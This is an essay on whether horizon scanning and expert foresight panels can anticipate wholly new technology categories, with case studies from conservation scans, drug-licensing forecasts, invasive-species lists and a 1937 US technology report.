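# Can horizon scanning catch capability categories that nobody anticipated?

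## What horizon scanning is and what would count as a catch

Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of developments that are little known now but could matter later. Governments, health agencies, armed forces and companies use it to avoid unwelcome surprises from technology. It is one branch of foresight, a wider set of methods for thinking about the future that also includes expert panels and scenarios. Scanners look for weak signals, which are early, ambiguous signs of a change that may or may not grow. *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (UK Government Office for Science, 2025) says these signals "start off as background noise" and may turn out to be part of a pattern once someone connects them with other information.

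Horizon scanning is older than its name. Greely (2022), in *Governing emerging technologies*, repeats a story that the term first appeared in the title of a 1995 business publication by Bill Gates. The US Congress had run an Office of Technology Assessment since 1972, which had a duty to give early indications of what new technology might do. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995. Greely, a law professor who studies the biosciences, compares scanning to watching low-pressure areas off the west coast of Africa, where a few become hurricanes, others pass as rain, and the watcher is often wrong.

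Whether scanning can catch something wholly new matters to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test and study advanced AI models for serious risks. Britain's opened in 2023 with a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, 2023). Now called the AI Security Institute, it tests leading models before their release, but its staff can write tests only for abilities that somebody has already thought of.

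A forecaster attaches a date, a quantity or a probability to an event that already has a name. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives an example from 1972, a forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which was about ten parts too high. A horizon scanner works one step earlier and asks which events deserve a name. The usual product is a list of things to watch, often without dates or odds, which makes a scan much harder to grade than a forecast. But no forecaster can put a probability on a category that nobody has yet written into a question, so scanning has to come first for wholly unfamiliar categories. Scanners who rank their items by likelihood are also forecasting, if only roughly.

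### The stages of a scan

In *Models of Horizon Scanning*, a study for the European Commission, Cuhls, Erdmann and colleagues (2015) examined scans in governments and companies. They chose cases with a reputation for success, so the study probably makes scanning look better than it usually is. Methods varied a great deal, but the scans followed much the same general order: set the scope, collect signals, filter them, rank what is left, and report.

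Setting the scope of a scan means deciding what field to search, how far ahead, and for whom. The European Medicines Agency looks three to ten years ahead for anything that could change how companies develop medicines or how regulators handle them, according to *Horizon scanning at EMA* (2026). Philips, the electronics company, ran a scan on kitchen equipment. A scan can miss something unfamiliar because nobody searches outside the scope. A broad scope can miss it too, because technology scans tend to return the same candidates, such as biotechnology and nanotechnology, as Cuhls and colleagues observe.

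During collection, scanners gather material widely from journals, patents, news, conferences and conversations with experts. *Horizon Scanning for Medical Technologies* (2026), a framework for medical scans, describes searches that maximise sensitivity, meaning that the team accepts a lot of irrelevant material in order to miss as little as possible. When software does the searching, somebody usually has to supply keywords, which they can't do for something that has no name.

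Scanners then have to discard most of what they collect. In a Romanian project that Cuhls and colleagues describe, 17 master's students played an online game in which they worked in rotating pairs to judge 17,000 news items a month. About 2% passed as weak signals, and the organisers kept the top 30 each month, or roughly one item in 570. The students worked without a definition of a weak signal, relying on tacit judgement, and the organisers watched whether their judgements converged. Checking for convergence is a sensible guard against eccentric readers, though it might also count against a signal that only one odd reader was equipped to notice.

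Ranking is a second, slower way of discarding signals. For a Dutch scan of the world in 2050, experts scored about 150 signals on possibility, importance and desirability, and the team had 57 left after further workshops. An idea that nobody yet understands is likely to score low on possibility.

The last stage is the report. Greely thinks the biggest problem with scanning as governments now do it is that the results seldom reach a wider conversation. Scans are also hard to judge afterwards. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* (2026) points out that health scanners have no standard guidance on how to report the way they identify, select and prioritise items. When something arrives that was not in the published list, an outsider often cannot tell whether the team never found it or found it and rejected it.

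### Surprise, and who was surprised

The British government hopes to avoid "technology surprise", which the Government Office for Science's *Helping government to understand the technologies of the future* (2025) defines as "a disruptive and unexpected development in science or technology". The report lists three ways one can happen: a major breakthrough in a field, a new application or rapid adoption of an existing technology, and a convergence of different technologies that opens new possibilities. The office's article for the technology trade body techUK, *Scanning the horizon for the next technology surprise* (2025), gives ChatGPT as an example and concedes that something may still happen "that no one could have predicted".

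"Unexpected" needs an owner, though, and the definition does not supply one. A development can astonish a minister and bore a laboratory. It helps to sort surprises by who had the idea beforehand, which gives four grades of novelty:

1. The category has a name and nobody knows the date. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, at least five years earlier than US intelligence had estimated, as Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, recall. Code-breaking by quantum computer is in that position today.
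2. Specialists know about it, but it is not on the scanner's list. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese AI model released in 2025, was a shock to US policymakers and, Langan Riekhof and Lin say, no shock to most AI researchers.
3. The parts are known, and nobody on record has conceived the combination. The smartphone joined a miniaturised computer to a cellular telephone. It belongs in this grade for a scan made before anyone had proposed the device, and in one of the grades above for any later scan.
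4. It rests on a discovery that nobody has made yet, as penicillin did before 1928.

Aven (2015) also sorts surprises this way in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*. The paper distinguishes extreme events that nobody knows about, those that other people know about and we do not, and those that people have considered but judged too improbable to believe in. A scan can itself produce the third kind by filtering out a possibility as too improbable.

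The important distinction is between the second grade, where scanners missed something that somebody knew, and the third, where nobody had thought of it and asking more people or reading more papers would not have turned up the idea already formed. The best-known evidence on how often each happens is *Capability Surprise* (2009), a report by the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The board reviewed surprises from Pearl Harbor onwards and concluded that nearly every one had been "foreseen by someone, somewhere". Either the warnings had been lost among hundreds of equally plausible ones, or ignoring the risk had been easier than acting on it.

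That finding does not carry over neatly to technology. The board started from events and looked back for warnings, a search that will usually turn up something. Most of its eighteen entries are attacks or political shocks, such as the Tet Offensive and the hostage-taking in Iran. The few that are about technical capability, including Sputnik and a Chinese anti-satellite weapon, were things that engineers had long thought possible. The board also names a failure of imagination as a cause in half of the entries. This fits the finding only if the people who imagined the event were not the people who had to decide, which seems to be what the board believed. So the review is good evidence that scanners and their customers overlook what others know, but it offers almost no evidence on whether anyone can see a category that nobody has conceived.

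Whether penicillin counts as unforeseeable depends on how the category is worded. No scanner in 1920 could have listed that particular mould, but the category "drugs that cure bacterial infections" already included Salvarsan, which doctors had been using since 1910 to treat syphilis, a bacterial disease.

### Grain

A capability category is a kind of thing that a technology lets someone do, such as finding flaws in software. A better score at a known kind of task is not a new category. A category's grain is how broadly or narrowly it is defined. "Misuse by malicious actors" is so broad that almost any harmful technology would fit, and a scanner who lists it can hardly be wrong. "An AI model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software without human help" is specific enough that it might never arrive, so if a scanner lists it and it does arrive, that is some evidence of the scanner's foresight.

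Official lists classify technologies at several levels of detail. The Government Office for Science's taxonomy, for example, sorts more than 350 technologies into eight families, with finer levels beneath them. Nearly any invention will fall into one of the eight families, so a hit at that level counts for very little, while a hit at the finest level might count for a lot. Old predictions can be hard to judge when nobody fixed the level of detail in advance. Muehlhauser quotes one from 1964, that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet made that true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

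The standard for how narrowly to define a category is a practical one, since no single level of detail is correct. A category is narrow enough when someone could prepare for it specifically, by writing a test or changing a rule, and could say beforehand what would show that it had not arrived. It is too narrow when it names one product or one recipe, because the prediction can then fail for reasons unrelated to whether the danger was real.

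### Counting hits and misses

Once the breadth of a category is fixed, scoring is simple arithmetic. A hit is a listed category that arrives, a false alarm is a listed category that does not, and a miss is an unlisted category that arrives. In an invented example, a team lists 20 categories, and over the following ten years 16 new categories arrive, 8 of them from the list. The team has 8 hits, 12 false alarms and 8 misses.

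| | Arrived | Did not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| On the list | 8 hits | 12 false alarms |
| Not on the list | 8 misses | no sensible count |

Precision is the share of listed items that arrived, here 8 out of 20, or 40%. Recall is the share of arrivals that had been listed, here 8 out of 16, or 50%. The empty cell in the table would hold the unlimited number of things that nobody listed and that never happened.

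Each figure is easy to improve at the expense of the other. A team that lists 400 categories and catches 14 of the 16 has a recall of 88% but a precision of 3.5%, and its readers face the same problem the Defense Science Board described, with hundreds of equally plausible warnings. Coarse categories are a worse problem because they can improve both figures. Suppose the original team adds a twenty-first item, "misuse by malicious actors", and four of its eight misses were things that criminals could use. A lenient scorer would now credit the team with 12 of the 16 arrivals, raising recall to 75% and precision to 43% (9 items out of 21), although nobody is better prepared. Safe bets can also inflate the scores, which is why Muehlhauser wants to compare any set of forecasts with a naive baseline, such as a poll of educated laypeople or a simple extrapolation of the trend.

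For surprises, recall matters most, but it is harder to measure than precision. Precision can be checked using only the scanner's own list, while recall also requires a list of everything that arrived, which should be compiled by someone who did not start from the scanner's list. Health agencies have run scans for decades, but as late as 2004 Simpson, Hyde and colleagues reported in *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* that nobody had quantitatively evaluated the agencies' predictions.

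Evaluations of horizon scanning often use substitute measures. Spain's scan of non-drug health technologies listed 338 items between 2016 and 2023. *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) found, in a preliminary analysis of the scan's main sources, that 31% later received a full official assessment. This resembles precision, but it counts a technology as having arrived when an agency writes a report on it, and an agency that reads the scan may choose its subjects from it. In Singapore, Ng, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *PD156 Scanning The Right Horizons*, compared 20 technologies that their own agency had assessed with a Canadian agency's list of top trends, and found that 70% fell in the same fields. Such agreement is reassuring about ordinary competence, but it cannot reveal a blind spot that both agencies share.

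Lead time is the time between a warning and the arrival of what it warned about. The Spanish team reports a lead time of three years. The figure depends on what counts as arrival, which could be a first demonstration, a first use or widespread adoption, so the scorer has to choose a definition before checking the outcomes.

### The test for a real catch

A scan has made a catch when somebody used it to name the category in advance, specifically enough to be useful, with enough time to act, and by a method that can do this repeatedly. The method must be repeatable because a few of the thousands of published lists will look prophetic by luck, and one such success is not a reason to trust the next list.

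In January 2015, Greely and thirteen other academics met in California to discuss CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that dated from 2012. They advised against using it, for the time being, to make changes that children would inherit. The first children with edited genomes were born in China in October 2018. The group had named the category in advance and with useful precision. The lead time of three years and nine months was enough for national academies to hold a summit and publish reports, but not enough to stop the scientist responsible. Greely calls the meeting a partial success and admits that CRISPR was arguably too well established by 2015 to count as something on the horizon. The case also doesn't show a repeatable method, because the meeting took place only after one of CRISPR's inventors had grown worried about the tool. And this was the easiest kind of surprise to anticipate, since theologians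 and philosophers had been arguing about inherited genetic changes since the 1960s and the group only added urgency.

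## Collecting and ranking early signals in conservation and medicine

William Sutherland, a conservation biologist at Cambridge, took up horizon scanning because conservationists had failed to anticipate the push for biofuels. In his 2006 State of the Union address, President George W. Bush announced a programme for introducing biofuels, and the European Union adopted similar policies. Conservationists had not discussed how the new crops might harm wildlife, and some had praised them. Sutherland and Ockendon, in *Conservation issues on the horizon*, say the community was "truly unprepared", though they think it could have seen biofuels coming if anyone had been looking. Sutherland, Clout and colleagues, in *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010*, identify three moments when a scanner might have noticed biofuels: when the technology first appeared decades earlier, when farmers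 planted the first commercial crops, and when advocates took up the cause. Specialists knew about biofuels but conservationists did not have them on their list, which is the second of the four grades of novelty. The scan that Sutherland's group has run every year since 2009 is a good tool for surprises of that grade.

### From 96 suggestions to 15 issues

*A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, by Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, describes each step of the seventeenth scan. Twenty-six scientists, practitioners and policymakers each submitted two to five issues that might affect wildlife in the next five to ten years and that were, ideally, new and largely unknown. They drew on their own reading and asked others by email, on social media and in conversation, reaching an estimated 700 people. People outside the panel supplied five of the 15 issues published. One was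 the plastic cable that fibre-optic drones trail behind them, which may now amount to 2,900 km for every kilometre of the Ukrainian front line.

The panel collected 96 issues in this way but scored only 88. The organisers ruled out six because they dealt with current shifts in international funding, and merged two pairs of duplicates. Each panellist then gave every issue one confidential mark from 1 to 1,000 for its novelty and likely impact combined. Marking 88 summaries is tiring, so the organisers handed out the list in three orders to keep the same issues from always coming last. They then converted each panellist's marks into ranks.

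The organisers then edited the list by hand. They merged two more issues that overlapped, removed one that raised ethical concerns, which they do not describe, and another that an earlier scan had covered, and added the next two in the ranking. Three issues failed a novelty test because more than 55% of the panellists had already heard of them. Panellists could argue for keeping a well-known issue or one that had ranked too low, and one issue was kept this way. This left 35 issues.

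Each panellist looked into four or five issues that others had submitted, so each issue had about three readers. The panel met in September 2025, 23 of them in person and three online. They debated each issue in turn, scored it again out of 1,000, and learned the ranking only at the end. The 15 issues with the best median ranks went into the paper.

The procedure is a modified Delphi method, in which experts give their judgements privately, hear some of the others' views, and judge again. It is cheap, with an annual budget that Sutherland and Ockendon put at £9,000 around the time of the tenth scan. *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* (Sutherland, Aveling and colleagues, 2014) and *A horizon scan of emerging global biological conservation issues for 2020* (Sutherland, Dias and colleagues) suggest that the procedure has changed little.

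| Scan for | Panellists | Issues suggested | Issues discussed | Issues published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 23 | 61 | 41 | 15 |
| 2014 | 20 | 81 | 43 | 15 |
| 2020 | 23 | 89 | 38 | 15 |
| 2026 | 26 | 96 | 35 | 15 |

About one in six suggestions to the conservation scan is now published, compared with one news item in 570 that got through in the Romanian game. These rates are not directly comparable, because the conservation panellists do most of their discarding before they submit anything. They each choose a handful of issues from a year's reading, and nobody records what they pass over.

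### How an odd item drops out

An issue can enter the scan only if a panellist, or somebody a panellist asks, already knows about it. The seven hundred contacts cover conservation well but other fields thinly. Sutherland and Ockendon admit that they have "particularly struggled" to find people with a good grasp of new technologies. The scan's coverage of technology therefore depends on what ecologists happen to read about subjects such as computer chips or gene editing.

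The marking also loses information because a single mark covers both novelty and impact, and the strangest items rate differently on the two. In the first scan, the lowest mark meant either that an issue was well known or that it was poorly known and fairly unimportant, so an obscure item could get the same mark as a well-known one. A panellist who reads a 200-word summary of something wholly unfamiliar can be sure that it is new but can only guess at its effects, and will probably guess low if they cannot picture a mechanism.

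Some evidence from medicine suggests that experts lose important items at this step. *Past speculations of the future* (Doos, Packer and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier study in which oncologists judged the likely impact of emerging cancer drugs over five years. They were good at recognising the drugs that would not matter much, but they missed 37% of the drugs that needed guidance for doctors. Since these were named drugs in the oncologists' own speciality, a mixed panel would probably do no better with an unfamiliar idea from somebody else's field.

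Converting panellists' scores to ranks keeps those who score generously from having more influence than those who score low. It also discards information about how strongly each panellist felt. If a panellist gives one issue 1,000 and the next best 400, the two end up one place apart.

The median then makes it hard for a minority to get an issue onto the list. If 12 of the 26 panellists rank an issue first out of 35 and the other 14 rank it 25th, the two middle ranks are both 25, so the median is 25 and the issue fails. Its mean rank would be (12 × 1 + 14 × 25) ÷ 26, or about 14, which would probably have got it published. Sutherland and Ockendon explain that the group moved from means to medians to reduce bias, and a median stops one enthusiast from getting a pet subject onto the list. But it also keeps out a new technology backed only by the one panellist who understands it, because that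 panellist's marks follow the same pattern as the enthusiast's.

The organisers let panellists bring back issues that have been eliminated. Panellists brought back six in the first scan and four in the scan for 2014. Another four issues in the scan for 2014 went straight to the discussion because the organisers had accidentally left them out of the first round. One panellist can get an issue to the meeting and try to persuade the others there, but the issue then needs a high enough median score, like any other.

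The readers who check an issue before the meeting are usually not experts in it. In the scan for 2020, this followed from a rule that nobody could check an issue they had submitted. Non-experts may have fewer preconceptions, but with a few weeks to prepare they will mostly look for publications, and an idea that has not produced any will seem unsupported.

The issues that make the final list tend to have a literature already. One of the 15 for 2026 is an "unanticipated change" in the Southern Ocean. Climate models had projected that its surface would keep getting fresher as the Antarctic ice melted, but satellites have shown it getting saltier since 2015. The item is useful to conservationists, few of whom will have heard of it. But the change had been under way for ten years when the scanners listed it, and they learned of it from the oceanographers who had measured it.

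### The first list after ten years

*Ten Years On* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the 15 topics of the first scan. Five, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile phones to observe the environment, appeared to have had widespread "salience and effects". Six had moderate effects, one had a low effect, and three had not emerged.

To measure effect, the reviewers wrote a short review of each topic, tracked how many scientific articles and news stories mentioned it before and after 2009, and used a Delphi-style scoring round to judge how much its importance had changed. They also compared what 12 conservation organisations knew and did about the topics in 2010 and in 2018. In the 2010 survey, about three-quarters of respondents had never heard of microplastics, and more than half had never heard of synthetic meat. By 2018, awareness had risen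 for most of the topics.

The scan's precision is therefore 33% (5 of 15) if only widespread effects count, and 73% (11 of 15) if moderate effects count as well. Sutherland and Ockendon read the results generously, writing that "almost all" of the issues have grown in importance. Even 33% looks respectable for a list of issues that most conservationists had never heard of.

Counting mentions of a topic measures attention better than it measures effects. For example, the first scan listed synthetic meat because factories might replace farms, which could cut greenhouse gases, free land and ease pressure on fish stocks. When the review came out in 2019, people were talking about synthetic meat, but no shop or restaurant sold it and it had not freed any pasture. The first commercial sale took place in Singapore in December 2020.

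The review also needs a baseline. Scientists publish more every year on most subjects, so a rising count alone is weak evidence. A natural baseline is the 46 issues that the panel considered in 2009 and left out. If publications on those issues grew just as fast, the panellists were good at suggesting issues, but their two rounds of marking added nothing. The people who graded the list also belonged to the group that drew it up. This doesn't make the grades wrong, but someone else should repeat the grading.

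### What was already in print in 2009

The first scan's reference list is good evidence of how new its best hits were. For microplastics, it cites *Lost at sea*, a 2004 paper in *Science*, and work from 2007 on how plastics carry pollutants. Marine scientists had identified the problem at least five years before the scan, so microplastics, like biofuels, belong in the second grade.

Synthetic meat was even less of a discovery. The scan cites *The Times* and *Popular Mechanics* from 2007 and *Wired* from 2008. A Dutch sausage maker could already turn pig stem cells into muscle fibre in two weeks, at an estimated cost of $10,000 to $100,000 a kilogram. A $1 million prize was on offer for the first person to sell the public tasty laboratory-grown chicken by the end of June 2012. The category already had a name and only the date of its arrival was uncertain, so this hit falls in the first grade.

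For mobile sensing, the scan cites a 2009 *Nature* article, *Phoning in data*, so this hit also belongs in the second grade. But Sutherland, Clout and colleagues also imagined identification apps that would consider only the species present at that place and season, then send the record automatically to a central database. Bird-watching apps now work much like this. The scan gives no source for the combination, so it is the only candidate on the list for the third grade, a new combination of known parts. However, a missing citation is weak evidence that nobody had thought of it, and programmers were writing thousands of new phone apps that year.

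The other topics follow the same pattern. Lionfish from the Indo-Pacific had been turning up off the eastern United States since 1992. Nanosilver, which kills microbes, was an ingredient in at least a fifth of the 800 or more nanotechnology products on sale. Sutherland, Clout and colleagues acknowledged this and recommended paying more attention to subjects "established in other disciplines" that conservationists had not yet connected with their own work. They made that connection for microplastics and synthetic meat roughly six years before those topics reached the wider public. The scan was useful because it gave conservationists early access to what other professions already knew.

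The review traced what had become of the 15 listed topics but did not look for issues the scan had missed, so it offers no estimate of recall. In 2014, Sutherland and colleagues had already suggested that scans might be judged by whether they reduced the proportion of emerging issues that nobody had identified. That test would need an independent list of the developments that mattered most to conservation in the 2010s. Biofuels are the only miss that the group discusses at any length, and they came before the first scan.

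More recent reviews of past scans are less strict. The scan for 2026 revisits six issues that the scanners chose from the scan for 2016. Its most striking claim is that "artificial superintelligence" has developed rapidly. The evidence is that conservationists now use AI to identify species, process images and sound recordings, and make maps. These changes are important, but they would fit a prediction that "computers will get better at ecology" just as well. The 2016 label names something much more specific than image recognition in camera traps, so it counts as a hit partly because it was matched loosely to what happened.

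### Whether the false alarms were warnings that worked

People who run horizon scans can reply that a warning may look false because people acted on it. Sutherland and colleagues say that preventing a plausible threat is arguably the greatest value of scanning. Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) describes the aim of scanning as preparedness rather than accuracy. If this is right, counting hits and false alarms could lower a scan's score for threats it helped prevent.

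The conservation horizon scan for 2012 listed sterile farming, the practice of clearing wildlife and vegetation from around fields to keep germs off the crops. American regulators putting a new food safety law into effect learned of the ecological risk partly from the scan, according to a personal communication that Sutherland and colleagues cite. The scan for 2016 warned of unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean as the ice retreats. Five Arctic coastal states had already signed a declaration against it in Oslo in July 2015, before the scan appeared. An agreement that took effect in 2021, with China, Japan, Russia, the United States and the European Union among its signatories, rules out such fishing for at least 16 years. The threat was real, but the scanners seem to have repeated a warning that diplomats were already acting on.

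Heeded warnings are a much weaker explanation for the three topics from 2009 that did not emerge. Sutherland and Ockendon name one of them, a change in denitrifying bacteria. These microbes live in estuary mud and turn nitrogen from sewage and fertiliser into harmless gas. Cores from Narragansett Bay in Rhode Island showed that the mud had switched from removing nitrogen to adding it, and the panel thought other estuaries might be going the same way. Nobody knew the cause. The main suspect was a changing climate, which nobody has since reversed. Nobody had a way to act on the warning, so heeding it cannot explain why the topic faded.

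For either of the other two topics, the explanation would need a threat that people could choose to avoid, and a record of somebody holding back partly because of the warning. Some topics on the list were avoidable threats, such as spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet or foreign governments buying up farmland in poor countries, but others, such as volcanoes breaking through thinner polar ice, were not. Records of people holding back because of a warning are scarce. *Enhancing the value of horizon scanning through collaborative review* observes that conservation organisations often do not use the results of scans, because the scanning is detached from their established priorities. In the scan for 2026, Sutherland and colleagues concede that it is not possible to tell whether listing an issue affected what happened to it.

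A scan's influence could also inflate its successes. If a scan is influential enough to make true warnings look like false alarms, it can also make its topics famous, and the ten-year review counted fame as part of a hit. Anyone who excuses the three failures on these grounds should be ready to mark down some of the five successes. It is safer to count the bacteria as a false alarm and to leave the other two as false alarms until someone produces the evidence. One or two false alarms in a list of 15 are acceptable, since a panel that never raised any would be choosing only topics it was already sure about.

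### Watching a pipeline

Scanning for new medicines is different because drugs take years to reach the market and leave evidence along the way. A company that wants to sell a drug in Europe must test it on patients, then apply to a regulator and wait for a licence. In England, the state-funded Horizon Scanning Research and Intelligence Centre looked for this evidence on behalf of the National Health Service. Its staff asked companies what they were developing and read the trade press, the scientific literature and commercial databases. They aimed to give about 20 months' notice of a new drug and about 15 months' notice of a new use for an old one.

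Doos, Ward and colleagues (2016), in *Accuracy of pharmaceutical company licensing predictions*, used the centre's records to test how well companies predicted their own licensing dates. They took every new drug and new use that the European Medicines Agency licensed from 2009 to 2013, except for a few groups such as vaccines and generic copies, which left 194 cases. They then looked up when companies had told the centre they would apply and when they expected the licence, and counted a prediction as accurate if it fell within a month of the true date.

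The centre held a predicted date for 123 of the 194 drugs, or 63%. Companies predicted the application date correctly 44% of the time and the licence date 24% of the time, which makes sense because a company decides when to apply, while the regulator largely decides when to approve. Of the 80 drugs with predictions for both dates, only nine had both right. The wrong predictions tended to be too early, and one company expected its licence 75 months before it came.

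Predictions made within two years of the licence were only somewhat more accurate than earlier ones, with about 27% correct (17 of about 63) compared with 20% (9 of 45). With numbers this small, the difference could be chance. The detailed results show that about two-thirds of the accurate predictions came from those two years, although the study's abstract reads as if two-thirds of the predictions made in that period were accurate. Doos and colleagues conclude that the centre's notice periods strike a reasonable balance between earliness and accuracy. They may be right, but the predictions are not accurate enough for a health service to plan around the predicted month.

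These figures concern the easiest kind of surprise to anticipate, because every drug in the study had a name, a maker and a disease to treat, and only the date was unknown. Unlike the conservation review, the study had a full list of arrivals, the regulator's register, which the scanners did not compile, so it comes close to measuring recall. However, the centre's staff may have known about some of the 71 drugs without a predicted date and never got a date from the company. Recall therefore lies between 63% and 100%. Scans of conservation issues or of technology in general have no such register.

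There is less evidence on longer-range forecasts. Doos and colleagues also searched for studies that had forecast health technologies 3 to 20 years ahead and had reported their methods. They excluded shorter forecasts, reasoning that these mostly track technologies already in late development. Of the fifteen studies that qualified, thirteen relied on experts, alone or with other methods, and only two built scenarios. Apart from the study of oncologists, Doos and colleagues knew of only one evaluation of such forecasts' accuracy. It covered four technologies, including robot-assisted surgery and a replacement heart valve, and found 5 of 20 predictions inaccurate. That is a decent result, but all four technologies were already familiar enough for somebody to ask detailed questions about their adoption and finances.

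In *Horizon scanning for invasive alien species with the potential to threaten biodiversity in Great Britain*, Roy, Peyton and colleagues (2014) started from a working list of 591 species. Experts scored the species on how likely they were to arrive within ten years, establish themselves and harm native wildlife, and agreed on 30 that posed a high risk. They ranked the quagga mussel first, and it turned up in a river west of London in autumn 2014. The Asian hornet, another of the 30, appeared in Gloucestershire in September 2016.

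These are excellent predictions by the standard for a useful category. A species is specific enough to prepare for, because a government can train beekeepers to recognise a hornet or ask anglers to clean their boots, and its arrival leaves little doubt that the prediction was right. The experts' judgement also mattered, since choosing 30 species from 591 is hard and the mussel they ranked first did arrive.

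But nobody had to imagine a new category to foresee these invasions. The quagga mussel had already spread from the Black Sea region into Dutch and German rivers, and the hornet had been breeding in France for about a decade. Biologists had described both species, had seen what they did elsewhere and knew the routes by which they might reach Britain. Medicines are similar, because the law requires a company to declare a drug before selling it. Even a drug that works in an entirely new way has to go through trials, so a scanner can hear of it in good time without having imagined it. In both fields, the scanner can start from known candidates, whether they are on a list that somebody else has to keep or already living in a neighbouring country.

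Ash dieback shows how a scan can miss a threat that nobody has identified yet. Ash trees in Poland began dying in the early 1990s, but biologists didn't describe the fungus responsible until 2006. It reached Britain by 2012. A scan in 2010 could have named the disease and given a couple of years' warning, but a scan in 1990 could not have included it, however carefully it scored other tree diseases for likelihood of arrival and harm.

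## Asking expert panels to name future technologies

Where no regulator keeps a list of upcoming technologies, a scanner can still ask leading experts what they expect their field to produce. Governments have convened expert panels for this since at least the 1930s, and the early reports are now old enough to judge. One that President Franklin Roosevelt took on a cruise in the summer of 1937 is a good test case, because a physicist who had worked through the following decades later read it and noticed what the panel had left out.

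### Thirteen inventions to watch

In 1937 the National Resources Committee, a federal planning body, published *Technological trends and national policy, including the social implications of new inventions*. The sociologist William Ogburn directed the work. Time's *Whither Technology?* put the report's length at 450,000 words. Ogburn wanted the government to prepare for the social effects of inventions. He argued that if officials had foreseen the car, they would have built wider roads and planned cities better.

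The committee picked out 13 inventions that "may soon be widely used" and asked for an immediate study of them. *From the July 31, 1937, issue* (Science News Letter, 1937) lists them as the mechanical cotton picker, air conditioning, plastics, the photoelectric cell, artificial fibres made from cellulose, synthetic rubber (misprinted as "synthetic fiber"), prefabricated houses, television, facsimile transmission, car trailers, petrol made from coal, steep-flight aircraft such as helicopters, and tray agriculture (growing crops in tanks of nutrient solution). All 13 already existed in some form, so they belong in the first grade of novelty, where the category has a name and only the date is unknown.

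The committee started with things that existed because inventions had taken decades, on average, to become important. *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, a newspaper summary of the committee's report, gives its figures for 19 very useful inventions introduced between 1888 and 1913. An average of 24 years passed between the first working model or patent and the first practical use, another 14 before commercial success, and another 12 before the invention became important. With 50 years' notice, a government that watched inventors closely would seldom be surprised. But some inventions developed faster than these averages, and war was about to speed up several more. Less than seven years separated the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938 from the first atomic bomb.

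The list was a good guide to which existing inventions would spread. By 1962 about nine in ten American homes had a television, and synthetic rubber became essential after Japan cut off the natural supply in 1942. But petrol from coal never caught on in the United States, and tray agriculture stayed small. The committee also did well on some side effects. It asked whether the cotton picker would push farm workers out of the South into northern and western cities, and thought that air conditioning "may or may not" draw factories southwards. Both things happened, although the second forecast would have been correct either way. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) reports that side effects are usually harder to predict than the inventions themselves.

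### What Charles Townes found missing

Charles Townes, who shared the 1964 Nobel Prize in Physics for work behind the laser, was much less impressed. In a public lecture, *Surprise and Sociology in Multi-Disciplinary Sciences* (1993), he said the panel had been asked about the next 25 years and had missed "all the important new and most exciting things". He named antibiotics, nuclear energy, jet aircraft, rocketry, radar, the transistor, computers and the laser.

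None of these eight is among the 13 inventions, so the main complaint is sound. But the panel could easily have mentioned some of them briefly in a report of 450,000 words, so it is safer to say that it gave them no priority. Townes also exaggerated, since television and plastics changed daily life as much as most things on his list. He also counted genetic engineering among the developments of those 25 years, although biologists did not splice DNA until 1972.

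The panel came closest with the computer. Its members considered the electron tube the greatest invention of the century, and according to the newspaper summary, the photoelectric cell, a relative of the tube, might "perform mathematical calculations". Engineers later built the first electronic computers and the first radar sets out of electron tubes, but the panel foresaw neither machine.

Section 1's grades can be applied to each of the eight by asking what somebody knew in July 1937.

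| Missing item | What existed in July 1937 | Grade of novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | Alexander Fleming's 1929 paper on penicillin | Second |
| Jet aircraft | A British patent from 1930 and an engine on a test bench | Second |
| Rocketry | Small liquid-fuelled rockets in several countries | Second |
| Radar | Secret American and British sets | Second |
| Computers | Relays, electron tubes and Alan Turing's theory | Second or third |
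| Laser | The physics, but no proposal for a device | Third |
| Transistor | Patents for a solid amplifier that nobody had made work | Second for the idea, fourth for the device |
| Nuclear energy | The name and the hope, but not fission | First for the category, fourth for the method |

Fleming's paper on penicillin had been in print for eight years when the 1937 report appeared, and Howard Florey's team at Oxford took up the drug soon afterwards. Few doctors in 1937 expected much of the mould, but the broader category of drugs that cure bacterial infections was front-page news. In December 1936 Roosevelt's son had recovered from a dangerous throat infection after doctors gave him one of the new sulfa drugs. The principles of the jet engine were not secret either. *Gas Turbines and Jet Propulsion* (1947), a National Bureau of Standards circular for beginners, notes that engineers had known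 them "for many years".

Computers are harder to grade. Charles Babbage had designed a programmable mechanical computer a century earlier, so the general idea was old. An electronic computer was a new combination of known parts, and the first people known to have pursued one were working in obscurity in Iowa and Berlin at about this time. Even at Bell Laboratories, where Townes worked, the mathematician George Stibitz had trouble persuading colleagues that digital computing was worthwhile. Most people "sort of laughed" when he wheeled a rack of relays from laboratory to laboratory to show that it could calculate accurately.

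The laser is the clearest case of the third grade. In 1917, Albert Einstein had described the underlying process, in which light prompts an excited atom to give off more light of the same kind. Physicists also knew how to bounce light between mirrors, but nobody on record in 1937 had proposed combining the two to make a powerful beam. Townes reached the idea through a microwave device he conceived in 1951.

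### Whether nuclear energy was unforeseeable

Townes excused the panel for missing nuclear energy. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who probably knew the atom better than anyone alive, had dismissed the hope of getting power from it as "moonshine". An American scientist told the newspapers he was pleased that Rutherford had called a halt to wild speculation. Otto Hahn's experiments did not reveal fission until 1938, so nobody could have told the panel how to release the energy.

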